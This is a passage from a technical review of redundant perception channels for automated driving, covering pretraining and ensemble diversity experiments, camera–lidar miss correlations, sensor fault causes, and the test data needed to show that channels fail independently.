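There is strong reason to doubt that these gains carry over to the networks used in vehicles. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with four different penalties that encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. With large networks such as ResNet-18, it made 61% of the ensembles worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s trained normally had a pooled accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 71.1% under a moderate penalty and 70.2% under a strong one.

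Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that a large network is confident and right on most images, where two networks can disagree more only if at least one makes a worse prediction. The penalty cannot be limited to the test images that the networks will get wrong, so it spreads disagreement over all of them, and most of the images it affected were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Large networks that predict a quantity instead of a class did benefit, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. That could matter for a channel that estimates distances.

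The penalty of Gottschalk and colleagues applies only to training images that a network gets wrong, so it should do less harm on easy images. But a large network often gets nearly all its training images right by the end of training, and then the penalty is close to zero and does little good.

Training the channels together carries further risks. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) reports that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than separately trained ones, because the networks learn to appear different without making usefully different predictions. A bug in the shared training run would also affect both channels.

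### What a detector loses without pretraining

Handwritten letters are easy to learn from scratch. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) is the classic test on a realistic task. It compares object detectors that use a ResNet backbone pretrained on ImageNet's labels with detectors that use the same backbone started from random weights. Both kinds were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a box around each object. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws fewer false boxes and places its boxes more accurately.

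They found that a detector trained from scratch can catch up with a pretrained one if it trains for long enough. The table shows AP for ResNet-50 trained on the full set of 118,000 images. A 2× schedule is 180,000 training steps, or about 24 passes through the data, and a 6× schedule is three times as long.

| Schedule | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
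| From scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

At the usual schedule, the scratch-trained detector was 3.5 points behind, but it caught up after three times as many steps. The same happened with a larger ResNet-101. He and colleagues needed only one other change, a normalization method that works when each training step uses just a few large images. The scratch-trained detectors scored about a point higher on the version of AP that requires tightly fitting boxes, possibly because ImageNet pretraining trains a network to recognize what is in an image but not to locate it.

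They then reduced the number of training images, and chose the training settings to suit the pretrained detector each time.

| COCO training images | AP, pretrained on ImageNet | AP, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch starts to fail when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the scratch-trained detector fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did but did far worse on new ones. Tuning its settings separately raised its AP only to 5.4.

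Whether a dataset is large enough for training from scratch depends on more than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, which has about 15,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch reached only 77.6 after eight times as many steps, against 82.7 for the pretrained one. VOC has 2.3 labelled objects per image, while COCO has about 7. VOC therefore has roughly 35,000 objects, between the 25,000 or so in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. He et al. suspect that the smaller number of objects and categories explains the gap, and the object counts are consistent with that. A team could therefore estimate whether it has enough data by counting labelled objects, though the threshold will differ between tasks.

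In the table, dropping the pretraining did not lower accuracy above 10,000 images, but both detectors lost about five points when the training set shrank from 118,000 images to 35,000. So training the second channel of a redundant pair from scratch loses little accuracy if it uses all the labelled data, but a lot if it uses only its own fraction of that data.

He and colleagues showed that a scratch-trained channel can match a pretrained one in quality, so its lower ρ would not have to make up for extra errors. They did not compare which objects the two detectors missed, so their experiment does not show how low ρ would be. The nearest evidence comes from Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, where a scratch-trained partner of similar quality reduced joint errors for most diseases, usually by a few percent.

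### Newer backbones and smaller tasks

A channel trained from scratch has to match better pretrained checkpoints now than in 2018, so a team that declines those weights gives up more than He and colleagues did. According to *Le-DETR* (2026), most current real-time detectors of one popular type use one of two backbone families, both pretrained on 4 million unlabelled images as well as ImageNet.

Larger models may also be harder to train from scratch. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compared random weights with distillation as starting points for a 300-million-parameter model that finds objects from a text description. Distillation trains the network to imitate the features of several existing networks. The model that started from random weights still performed worse after 230,000 training steps, and training from scratch to outline objects diverged early. Distillation avoids copying weights, but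 a channel that starts by imitating its partner's backbone may well learn the partner's blind spots.

Claims of training "from scratch" need checking because part of the network may still be pretrained. *CRISP* (2026) pretrained a network that combines camera and radar data for driving, but its "scratch" baseline also used a pretrained camera encoder. If that baseline were used as an independent second channel, it could still share camera weights with the first.

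Pretraining may hardly matter for very small networks. Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, trained detectors with backbones of 17,000 to 3.6 million parameters on colour images and tested them on infrared images of the same scenes. Above about 100,000 parameters, the benefit of ImageNet pretraining tended to grow with size. Below that, it was around zero. One of their datasets had only about 4,100 training images, close to the number at which the much larger detectors of He and colleagues broke down. A tiny network has less room to overfit, which may be why it did no worse without pretraining. A small backup channel on a cheap processor could therefore be trained from scratch with little loss of accuracy, although its overall accuracy would be low.

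The evidence from medical images is less certain. *USB Gym* (2026), a test environment in which a program moves an ultrasound probe to match a target view, compared three segmentation networks (which outline structures in the image) with versions trained from scratch. The final probe positions differed by 1.88, 0.58 and 0.04 mm, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the experiment was too small to show that the versions trained from scratch were equally good. For the first network, the data are compatible with a difference of more than 4 mm.

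### Pretraining on the target data

A team can also pretrain a backbone itself, using only the images or texts it already has for the task, so that the channel benefits from pretraining without using outside weights. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested this "self-pretraining" on ten text classification datasets. They pretrained a small language model, ELECTRA, on a task's training texts without labels, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with labels. They compared it with an off-the-shelf ELECTRA pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

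Self-pretraining recovered nearly all the performance lost by training from scratch. On QQP, which asks whether two online questions mean the same thing, a randomly initialized network scored 82.9%, an off-the-shelf pretrained network 90.3%, and a self-pretrained network 90.7%. Self-pretraining beat off-the-shelf pretraining on seven of the ten datasets while using 10 to 500 times less pretraining text.

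The two kinds of network also made different mistakes. The joint failure rates in the next table follow from the error inconsistency that Krishna and colleagues report, assuming each network has the accuracy reported for its kind. The last two columns give the accuracy of pooled answers.

| Task | Both wrong: two off-the-shelf | Both wrong: two self-pretrained | Both wrong: one of each | Pooled accuracy: better same-kind pair | Pooled accuracy: one of each |
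|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4.53% | 4.78% | 3.97% | 94.66% | 94.54% |
| QQP | 7.03% | 7.06% | 5.05% | 90.92% | 91.63% |
| MNLI | 14.50% | 18.14% | 12.25% | 82.37% | 82.31% |
| PAWS | 2.05% | 1.99% | 1.55% | 97.70% | 97.75% |
| DBPedia | 0.65% | 0.59% | 0.58% | 99.28% | 99.24% |
| Discovery | 70.86% | 73.70% | 70.21% | 25.25% | 25.02% |
| Yahoo | 32.71% | 32.11% | 30.32% | 65.32% | 65.64% |
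| Amazon | 3.08% | 3.10% | 2.56% | 96.40% | 96.51% |

The mixed pair failed together least often on all eight tasks. The reduction relative to the better same-kind pair ranged from 1% on Discovery to 28% on QQP, where ρ fell from about 0.70 to 0.48. But pooling the mixed pair's answers gave the best accuracy on only four tasks, and by less than a point each time. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the more varied errors brought no significant improvement.

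As with ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the pooled answer often follows the wrong network when the two disagree, because the more confident network's answer prevails. The effect is clear on Amazon, where product reviews are classified as positive or negative, because there are only two possible answers. Moving from two self-pretrained networks to one of each reduced the reviews that both got wrong from 3.10% to 2.56%, but the reviews on which only one was wrong and its answer prevailed rose from 0.50% to 0.93%. This offset most of the benefit, so the total error fell only from 3.60% to 3.49%.

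On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the self-pretrained network was also four points less accurate than the off-the-shelf network. The mixed pair did no better than the off-the-shelf network alone.

A detector that acts on either channel's report keeps the whole reduction in joint misses but raises more false alarms. On QQP, for instance, exactly one network was right on 8.9% of question pairs, compared with 5.3% for two off-the-shelf networks. These results are therefore more encouraging for redundant channels than the ensemble accuracies suggest. They also include error rates down to 1%, much closer to a safety channel's than those in most of the image experiments, although the benefit nearly vanished on DBPedia, the task with the lowest error rate.

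It is less clear whether this works as well for images. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier vision work in which backbones pretrained only on the data of a detection or segmentation task matched ImageNet-pretrained ones. But in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), wildlife classifiers did better when pretrained on ImageNet than on Snapshot Serengeti, a set of wildlife images much closer to the test data. In *A Self-Supervised Approach for Enhanced Feature Representations in Object Detection Tasks* (2026), a backbone pretrained on COCO without labels classified objects less accurately than the ImageNet-pretrained baseline on every measure.

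In both cases the closer dataset was also much smaller than ImageNet, so size may explain the result. A team with a large archive of unlabelled driving video has a better chance than these experiments suggest, because it can pretrain on far more images than it could afford to label.

### What a scratch-trained channel still shares

Labels are the most important thing the two channels still share. If the annotators never marked people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, both channels learn to ignore them, whatever weights they started from. Joint testing won't reveal this if the same annotators labelled the test images, because ignoring those people then counts as correct.

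Random labelling mistakes in the test set have the opposite effect and make independent channels look dependent. Suppose two yes-or-no detectors are each wrong on 1 image in 100, independently of each other, and 1 test label in 100 is wrong. On nearly all the mislabelled images, both detectors give the right answer and are scored as wrong. The measured ρ is then about 0.49, although the true value is zero. Some of the overlap in the EMNIST experiment may come from labelling mistakes, since even a person can't always tell a handwritten "i" from an "l". Before a team spends money on a second backbone, someone should look through the images on which both channels were scored as wrong.

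Training images from one collection share their gaps as well as their labels. If a dataset was recorded in dry weather, disjoint halves of it both lack snow, and a network trained from scratch has not seen web photographs that might include it. Bommasani and colleagues tentatively gave the same kind of explanation for their face experiment. Pairing a pretrained channel with a scratch-trained one is therefore safer than training both from scratch, unless the two channels have data from different sources. Ideally, "its own data" would mean data that a separate team collected in a different place and labelled under different instructions, but none of these experiments tried that.

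Teams also tend to reuse the code that loads and crops the images, the augmentation, the loss function and the validation set used for tuning. A mistake in any of these affects both channels, even if one starts from random weights. The same problem arises if a team saves money by labelling the data with a pretrained network, because the scratch-trained channel then learns that network's errors.

Separate weights and separate training data can't supply information the camera didn't record, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise found that training for independence brought limited benefit as long as all the networks received the same input.

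## Different sensors for the two channels

Two networks that receive the same image can differ only in how they interpret it. Using a different kind of sensor, or modality, for each channel also gives the channels different information. A lidar emits its own light, so it can still register a pedestrian on an unlit road where a camera records almost nothing. A camera can show a traffic cone that only two or three laser points have hit. The more causes of failure the two sensors share, the less independent the channels are.

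### Five views of one digit

Gottschalk and colleagues tried a small version of the idea alongside their experiments with networks that shared an input. They used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional point clouds, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They rotated the digits by five fixed angles, flattened each rotated copy into an image, and trained five small networks, one per angle. The table compares these networks with five that all received the same EMNIST letters.

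| Five networks, trained separately | Same image (EMNIST) | Own angle (3D-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single network | 91% | 70% to 82% |
| Average ρ between two networks | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| At least one of five right | 96% | 97% |
| At least two right | 94% | 92% |
| At least three right | 92% | 82% |
| All five right | 85% | 39% |

The five networks with separate views were much weaker individually, yet all five failed together slightly less often. They were still far from independent. Multiplying their error rates gives a joint failure rate of about 0.09%, but the measured rate was about 3%.

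The experiment had no control group of five networks that all received 3D-MNIST digits from one angle, so the effect of the different views on ρ can't be separated from the effect of changing the dataset. High error rates alone don't explain the fall in ρ, because the CIFAR-10 networks that shared an input were wrong about as often and had a ρ of 0.73. Adding the penalty for repeated mistakes brought no further benefit. A moderate penalty lowered ρ to 0.22, but the share of digits that at least one network got right fell slightly, to 96%.

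Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the result does not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, and could mislead in either direction. All five views are flat pictures of one noise-free object, made by the same procedure. Real sensors differ far more, since a camera records colour, a lidar distance and a radar speed, so they might fail together less often. They might also fail together more often, because rain, parked vans and distance can affect every sensor at once on a road, and 3D-MNIST includes none of these.

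### Camera and lidar tested on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) give the most useful count for real sensors in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes and recorded whether each one found each labelled object. Their main data are the 187,544 labelled objects in the validation set of nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving recorded by a car with six cameras and a roof lidar.

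The camera detector was StreamPETR and the lidar detector was TransFusion-L. On nuScenes they score 55.0 and 65.5 in mean average precision (mAP), the AP score averaged over object classes. An object counted as found if a detector reported it with a confidence of at least 0.3 and its box overlapped the true one by more than 0.3 when viewed from above. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

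Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects. The lidar detector alone found another 22.4%, the camera detector alone 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. The camera channel therefore missed 53.6% and the lidar channel 39.8%. If the channels failed independently at those rates, the share of objects missed by both would be 21.3%. The homogenization ratio is 31.2/21.3, or 1.46, and the correlation between the channels' misses (ρ) is 0.40.

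The camera also missed 78% of the objects that the lidar missed. In the clip art experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues, two networks trained from scratch had a similar error rate, and the second repeated 87% of the first one's errors. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Cao and colleagues do not report how often two lidar detectors miss the same objects. Still, the advantage of a second sensor over a second network on the same sensor may be smaller than one would expect.

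The miss rates are high partly because of the matching rule. A pedestrian's box is roughly 0.7 metres wide, and a box of the right size placed 0.4 metres to one side overlaps too little to count. Cameras estimate distance poorly, so some of the camera's misses must be pedestrians it detected but placed slightly wrong. Many of those detections would probably be good enough for emergency braking. The count also includes objects more than 50 metres away, where both detectors did badly.

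| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | ρ | Homogenization ratio | Share of lidar's misses that the camera repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 | 1.78 | 33% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 | 1.50 | 64% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 | 1.32 | 82% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 | 1.22 | 94% |
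| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 | 1.46 | 78% |

The second sensor helps a lot close to the car, where the camera detects two thirds of what the lidar misses, but beyond 50 metres the camera detects only 6% of it. The homogenization ratio moves in the opposite direction from ρ, but only because the ratio's maximum falls as the channels miss more.

In this table, lower miss rates go with lower correlation, which is mildly encouraging for a safety channel. But objects are harder to detect in some bands than in others, so a detector that improves at a fixed distance may not follow the same pattern.

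Far objects are hard for both sensors, but differences between the distance bands account for only about a quarter of the excess in shared misses over full independence. The bottom row of the table is an average of the rows above it, weighted by the share of objects in each band, and working backwards gives weights of about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21%. If the two detectors missed objects independently within each band, they would both miss about 23.6% of all objects. That is 2.3 points above the rate for full independence, while the actual rate is 9.9 points above it. The rest of the excess comes from other properties of the objects and from differences in distance within these fairly wide bands.

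### Which objects both sensors miss

To find those properties, Cao and colleagues recorded each object's distance, direction, category, size and visibility, and the number of lidar points that fell on it. They trained a classifier to predict from these attributes whether both detectors, only one or neither would find the object. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to see which attributes mattered in each distance band. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 metres, the object's size between 30 and 50 metres, and distance beyond 50 metres.

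Of the four outcomes, the classifier was best at predicting joint misses, the objects that neither detector found. It scored 0.81 on them, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 on objects that only the camera found. For example, 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points on them were found by neither detector. A small, distant object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so it is hard for both channels to detect.

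The camera is also a more useful backup for small objects than for large ones. Among the objects the lidar missed, the camera found 30% of the traffic cones, 27% of the pedestrians and 24% of the bicycles, but only 19% of the cars and 10% of the trucks. The camera therefore helps most with the road users a safety system is meant to protect, although 37.1% of pedestrians were missed by both channels. In the KITTI and Waymo driving datasets, pedestrians were again about three times as likely as cars to be found by the camera alone.

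The gap between the two detectors also depends on direction. The lidar detector found 7 percentage points more objects than the camera detector in front of the car, and 20 points more behind it. Cao and colleagues think the rear camera's wider lens is a likely cause. A pair validated on forward driving could give much less protection when the car reverses or changes lanes.

### Causes that reach both sensors

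These attributes leave out weather and lighting, which vary by scene rather than by object. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Buerkle et al., 2021) tested one camera detector and one lidar detector on real recordings. The next table gives their mAP on nuScenes. The columns cannot be compared with each other because the camera detector predicts 2D boxes in the image, while the lidar detector has to predict 3D boxes.

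| Recordings | Camera detector (YOLOv3) | Lidar detector (PointPillars) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7 | 56.2 |
| Day | 66.8 | 55.4 |
| Night | 41.7 | 57.9 |
| Rain | 60.2 | 53.1 |

At night the camera detector lost 25 points and the lidar detector gained a little, possibly because no sunlight interferes with the laser. On another dataset, A\*3D, the camera detector fell from 68.9 by day to 36.5 at night, while the lidar detector held steady. In rain, both detectors scored about 3 points lower than they did on all recordings.

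If the two channels miss objects independently within each condition, a condition that harms both sensors makes their misses correlated overall, while one that harms only one sensor does not. Suppose each channel misses 1% of objects in good conditions. Now let 5% of objects appear in the dark, where the camera misses 30% and the lidar still misses 1%. The camera's overall miss rate rises to 2.45%, but the correlation ρ stays at zero. If the 5% appear in fog instead, and both channels miss 30% of them, ρ becomes 0.17 and the joint miss rate is nearly eight times what independence would give.

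Fog appears to degrade both cameras and lidar. When Mirza and colleagues added simulated fog to the KITTI camera images, the camera detector's score fell from 77.5 to 34.2. They did not run the same test on lidar, but they cite earlier tests in which the detection rate of lidar sensors halved in fog and rain once visibility became poor.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic list of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, drawn from a literature review and sorted by root cause instead of by sensor. This makes it easier to look for common causes, which the last column of the table adds to their classification.

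| Root cause | In a camera | In a lidar | What could strike both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | damaged lens, dead pixels | weakening laser, worn scanning mechanism | overheating, a shared power supply |
| Environment | glare, raindrops on the lens, fog | scattering in fog, rain or snow, dirt on the window | bad weather, road dirt |
| Calibration | a shifted mount, drifting lens parameters | a shifted mount, drift with temperature | a collision or vibration that moves both mounts |
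| Software | errors in the image processor | errors in the firmware | a shared driver or clock |
| Synergistic | several faults interacting | several faults interacting | rain on a sensor that is already misaligned |

Possenti and colleagues relate the hardware, calibration and software rows to ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning electronics in vehicles. The environmental row belongs to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions. This division is useful for redundancy because broken components will mostly affect one sensor at a time, so a second sensor protects well against them, whereas weather tends to affect both.

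Even the hardware row has exceptions, since a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels. The taxonomy describes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how often they occur, so a team can use it to decide which common causes to test for but not to estimate how much they add to ρ. It also covers only corrupted signals, and detectors can miss small, distant objects, as Cao and colleagues' did, without any fault.

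Occlusion can also block a camera and a lidar together, because both need a clear line of sight. Mounting them apart helps a little. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), cameras usually sit lower on the vehicle, partly to cover the area beside the car that a roof lidar cannot reach. But a child behind a parked van is still hidden from both. Radar copes better with darkness and bad weather than either, but it produces false targets when its signal bounces off reflective surroundings.

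Errors in calibration, the record of where each sensor sits and points, can make the two channels disagree about an object's position. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the alignment between camera and lidar drifts by 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. An error of one degree shifts the estimated position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres. If only the camera has shifted, the lidar channel is unaffected, but a system that compares the two channels' positions may treat one pedestrian as two objects, each reported by a single channel. Both channels share the error if it lies in a common reference, such as the vehicle's own coordinate frame.

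Both channels can have the same timing fault even when their sensors differ. When the 2022 benchmark replaced half of the frames with copies of earlier ones, a camera-only detector fell from 34.9 to 17.3 mAP and a lidar-only detector fell from 56.8 to 26.1. The causes it lists include an unstable car computer and a cable without enough bandwidth. If both sensors feed one computer, a single stall freezes both channels at once.

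Camera and lidar detectors trained on a driving dataset such as nuScenes learn from the same three-dimensional boxes, so adding a second sensor does not remove the labelling mistakes that two camera channels would share. The test uses these boxes too, so it leaves out any object that annotators could not find in either the images or the lidar points. The true share of objects that both channels miss is therefore probably higher than 31.2%.

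### How image weights get into a lidar channel

A lidar network and a camera network can draw on the same pretrained image model, even though one takes points and the other takes pixels. Teams have a reason to borrow from image models because public collections of labelled lidar data are small compared with collections of photographs. Image2Point (2021) extends the filters of a network pretrained on photographs from two dimensions to three and reuses them on point clouds with little further training. SLidR (2022) uses distillation, training the lidar network to match the features that a pretrained image backbone computes for the same part of the scene. Later methods distil from larger backbones such as DINOv2.

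Copied filters still receive different data, so a filter that responds badly to a dark photograph doesn't necessarily respond badly to lidar points from the same street, which darkness doesn't affect. Distillation seems more dangerous than copying filters, because the target for each lidar point comes from the camera image of the same scene. If the image backbone can't distinguish the crouching child from the litter bin, the lidar network could learn the same confusion, even though the child and the bin have different shapes in the point cloud.

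A lidar channel can also use an image network at run time. Some detectors, such as PointPainting, attach the output of an image network to each lidar point before processing the points. Narayanan and colleagues describe PointPainting as combining image semantics with lidar points, but they label it lidar-only in their comparison of test scores. A team that picked its lidar channel from such a table could get one that depends on the camera.

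Lidar can also influence the camera channel through training. Some camera detectors learn to estimate depth from explicit depth targets, which usually come from lidar. Black cars in the rain can return almost no laser points, so a camera network trained this way gets few depth targets in the cases where the lidar channel needs a backup.

Nobody has measured how much any of this raises ρ. Cao and colleagues changed both the camera and the lidar detector in their tests, but they did not compare lidar networks with and without image pretraining. A team could do this with few resources by training the same lidar detector twice, once from random weights and once distilled from the camera channel's backbone, and counting how many of the camera's misses each version repeats.

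### Why a fused network is one channel

Most current detectors for automated driving feed camera and lidar data into a single network. That network may depend almost entirely on one sensor, in which case the other adds little redundancy. The 2022 benchmark tested this by damaging the lidar data and leaving the images intact. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Input | Undamaged | Half of the objects lose their lidar points | No lidar points at all | Only the front camera works |
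|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 56.8 | 28.4 | 0 | 56.8 |
| DETR3D | camera | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 3.3 |
| PointAugmenting | both | 46.9 | 21.3 | 0 | 31.6 |
| MVX-Net | both | 61.0 | 34.0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.9 | 34.6 | 0 | 64.4 |

Without lidar points, all three fused detectors found nothing, although every camera was working. In the column with half of the objects affected, each object had a 50% chance of losing its lidar points while remaining fully visible in the images. The fused detectors lost about half of their score, as the lidar-only detector did, so they used the images to detect almost none of the objects missing from the lidar data. The joint failure rate of the two channels was therefore roughly the lidar's own failure rate.

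Mirza and colleagues found the same with AVOD, an older fused detector. On daytime recordings from A\*3D, it scored 55.0 with both sensors, 0 without lidar and 56.7 without the camera. They suggest that AVOD uses the lidar points to propose candidate boxes and the camera only to refine them. If so, an object without lidar points never becomes a candidate, however clearly the camera shows it.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* sensibly proposes that a fused detector with one failed sensor should do at least as well as a detector built for the other sensor alone. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores 34.9, so a fused detector that loses its lidar should score at least that. If it can't, the paper argues, a team should run two separate networks and combine their outputs.

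The benchmark's researchers fine-tuned MVX-Net on simulated sensor faults, which raised its average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 but lowered its average score under lidar faults from 26.4 to 24.6. Newer designs put more effort into such training. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, randomly withhold sensor data from their network during training. A network trained this way may well keep working when one sensor fails, but it is still one channel because it makes only one decision.

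A fused network that relies on lidar can still be useful in a redundant system if the team treats it as a more accurate lidar channel and adds a separate camera channel to cover the loss of the lidar. The two channels would share the camera feed, and the team would have to make sure that they don't also share an image backbone.

### What the second sensor costs

The obvious cost is the hardware. Cameras are cheap and light, while Narayanan and colleagues describe lidar as still costly. Each sensor also needs its own network, computing time, cleaning and calibration. Once the sensors are aligned, one set of labelled boxes can serve both at no extra cost, but the channels then share any labelling mistakes. Separate labels would cost about twice as much. Recordings in snow or fog also cost extra. None of the four driving datasets that Mirza and colleagues used contains either.

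The accuracy of the weaker sensor's detector strongly affects how much the second sensor adds. Cao and colleagues kept the lidar detector fixed and tried three camera detectors, scoring between 29.8 and 55.0 mAP. The weakest found 13% of the pedestrians that the lidar had missed, the next 19% and the strongest 27%. For cars the shares were 9%, 13% and 19%. The strongest camera detector therefore recovered about twice as many of the lidar's misses as the weakest, so a team that economises on the backup channel loses much of the benefit of the extra hardware.

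False alarms are harder to assess, because Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects. If the system brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, its false alarm rate is

a₁ + a₂ − (the rate at which both raise a false alarm together)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates of the two channels. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on 1 frame in 100,000. At 20 frames per second, that is about one every 83 minutes. Two channels that always raised their false alarms together would brake just as often as one. Independent channels would brake for nothing about every 42 minutes. The independence that removes joint misses therefore nearly doubles the false alarms, if it extends to them.

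Channels that use different sensors probably also make false detections independently. Snowflakes can produce false detections in lidar, and reflections can in radar, but neither has much effect on a camera. Under either-channel voting, each of these false detections triggers the brakes.

Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of the false alarms, but the system would miss more objects. In the nuScenes counts, only 37.8% of the objects were found by both detectors, so a system that required agreement would miss 62.2%, compared with 39.8% for the lidar alone. With more channels, a system can require only some of them to agree. When Gottschalk and colleagues required two of their five digit networks to be right instead of one, the failure rate rose from 3% to 8%.

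Without a false alarm count, it is also hard to tell how much the camera contributed. The lidar found 60.2% of objects, and the camera added 8.6 percentage points, along with an unknown number of false detections. Lowering the lidar detector's confidence threshold would also have found more objects and raised more false alarms, without a second sensor. A fair comparison would set the pair and the single lidar detector to the same false alarm rate and count misses. Cao and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, but only to check that the patterns they found were stable.

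A team could also let the rule depend on the situation. For cars within 30 metres that have at least 50 lidar points on them, both detectors succeeded 89% of the time, so a nearby car that only the camera reports is suspicious, and the system could wait for confirmation. For a pedestrian or traffic cone with fewer than five lidar points, it could act on the camera alone, because so few points give the lidar detector little information. Cao and colleagues derived rules of this kind from their data, and the camera rule held in only 54% to 67% of the cases it covered. Both channels would also depend on such a rule, so if it is wrong about when to ignore a sensor, neither channel can correct the error.

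## How much test data it takes to show that the channels fail apart

Without evidence about how the failures of two different channels overlap, a team can claim only that the pair fails no more often than its better channel. Adding a second backbone, a scratch-trained network or a lidar therefore strengthens a safety argument only as far as tests can show its effect. Published correlations can't replace those tests, because most were measured at much higher error rates, and the correlation ρ can rise or fall as the channels improve.

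### The zero-failure bound

The simplest test runs both channels on N independent cases and finds no joint failure. If the true joint failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

For a joint rate below 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases.

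A system that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true joint failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, there is a 78% chance that 30,000 cases will include at least one joint failure. The tester can allow a few failures by testing more cases, as long as they decide in advance how many to allow. The next table applies the same reasoning to a limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Joint failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 passes |
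|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The pedestrian detector's channels each miss 1 object in 100, so if they were independent, their joint miss rate would be exactly 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would pass each of these tests only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a team needs channels whose true joint miss rate is lower than the rate it wants to claim.

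### Why a small correlation brings the test data back

Counting joint failures directly takes too many test cases when the target failure rate is very low. The alternative is to test each channel separately and multiply the two failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much this reduces the data needed for automated driving, and how much of that reduction remains if the channels are slightly correlated.

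Their best case starts from one death per 250 million kilometres of human driving. They require a system ten times safer than that and allot half of the remaining risk to perception. The tolerable rate, p_tol, is then one fatal failure in 5 billion kilometres. By the zero-failure bound, a direct test needs 15 billion kilometres without a fatal failure. They count only one frame every 10 metres, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and arrive at 1.5 trillion labelled frames.

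If the system has two independent channels and fails only when both do, each channel may fail once in √(5 billion), or about 71,000, kilometres. Both failure rates must hold at once, so each needs 97.5 percent confidence, which raises the factor of 3 in the bound to 3.7. Each channel then needs about 261,000 kilometres of testing, and the two together need 52 million frames.

If the channels' failures have correlation ρ, the system's failure rate for small p is about ρp + p², by the joint failure formula. If ρ is 0.01, the first term dominates, and each channel can fail at most once in 50 million kilometres. Testing both channels then takes 369 million kilometres, or 37 billion frames. That is about 40 times less than the direct test, compared with nearly 30,000 times less without the correlation. Redundancy saves the full amount only if ρ is about as small as p, here about 1 in 71,000.

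| What the team tests | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion frames | 23,000 trillion frames |
| Two independent channels, separately | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Two channels with ρ = 0.01, separately | 37 billion | 494 trillion |

The worst case assumes stricter safety demands, 99.99 percent confidence and one frame per metre. At the lowest labelling price given, €0.78 a frame, the three entries in the best-case column would cost about €1.2 trillion, €40 million and €29 billion respectively.

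At 95 percent confidence, testing each channel on its own test set takes more frames in total than testing the pair directly once the correlation ρ exceeds 0.41. The camera and lidar detectors of Cao and colleagues had a ρ of 0.40, though at miss rates far above those in this calculation.

The amount of test data needed for independent channels also depends on whether one case is a kilometre or a frame. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate failure rates per kilometre, so two failures coincide if they fall within the same kilometre. If they had to fall on the same frame, coincidences would be rarer and the data needed would drop from 52 million frames to about 5 million. For ρ = 0.01 the choice makes no difference.

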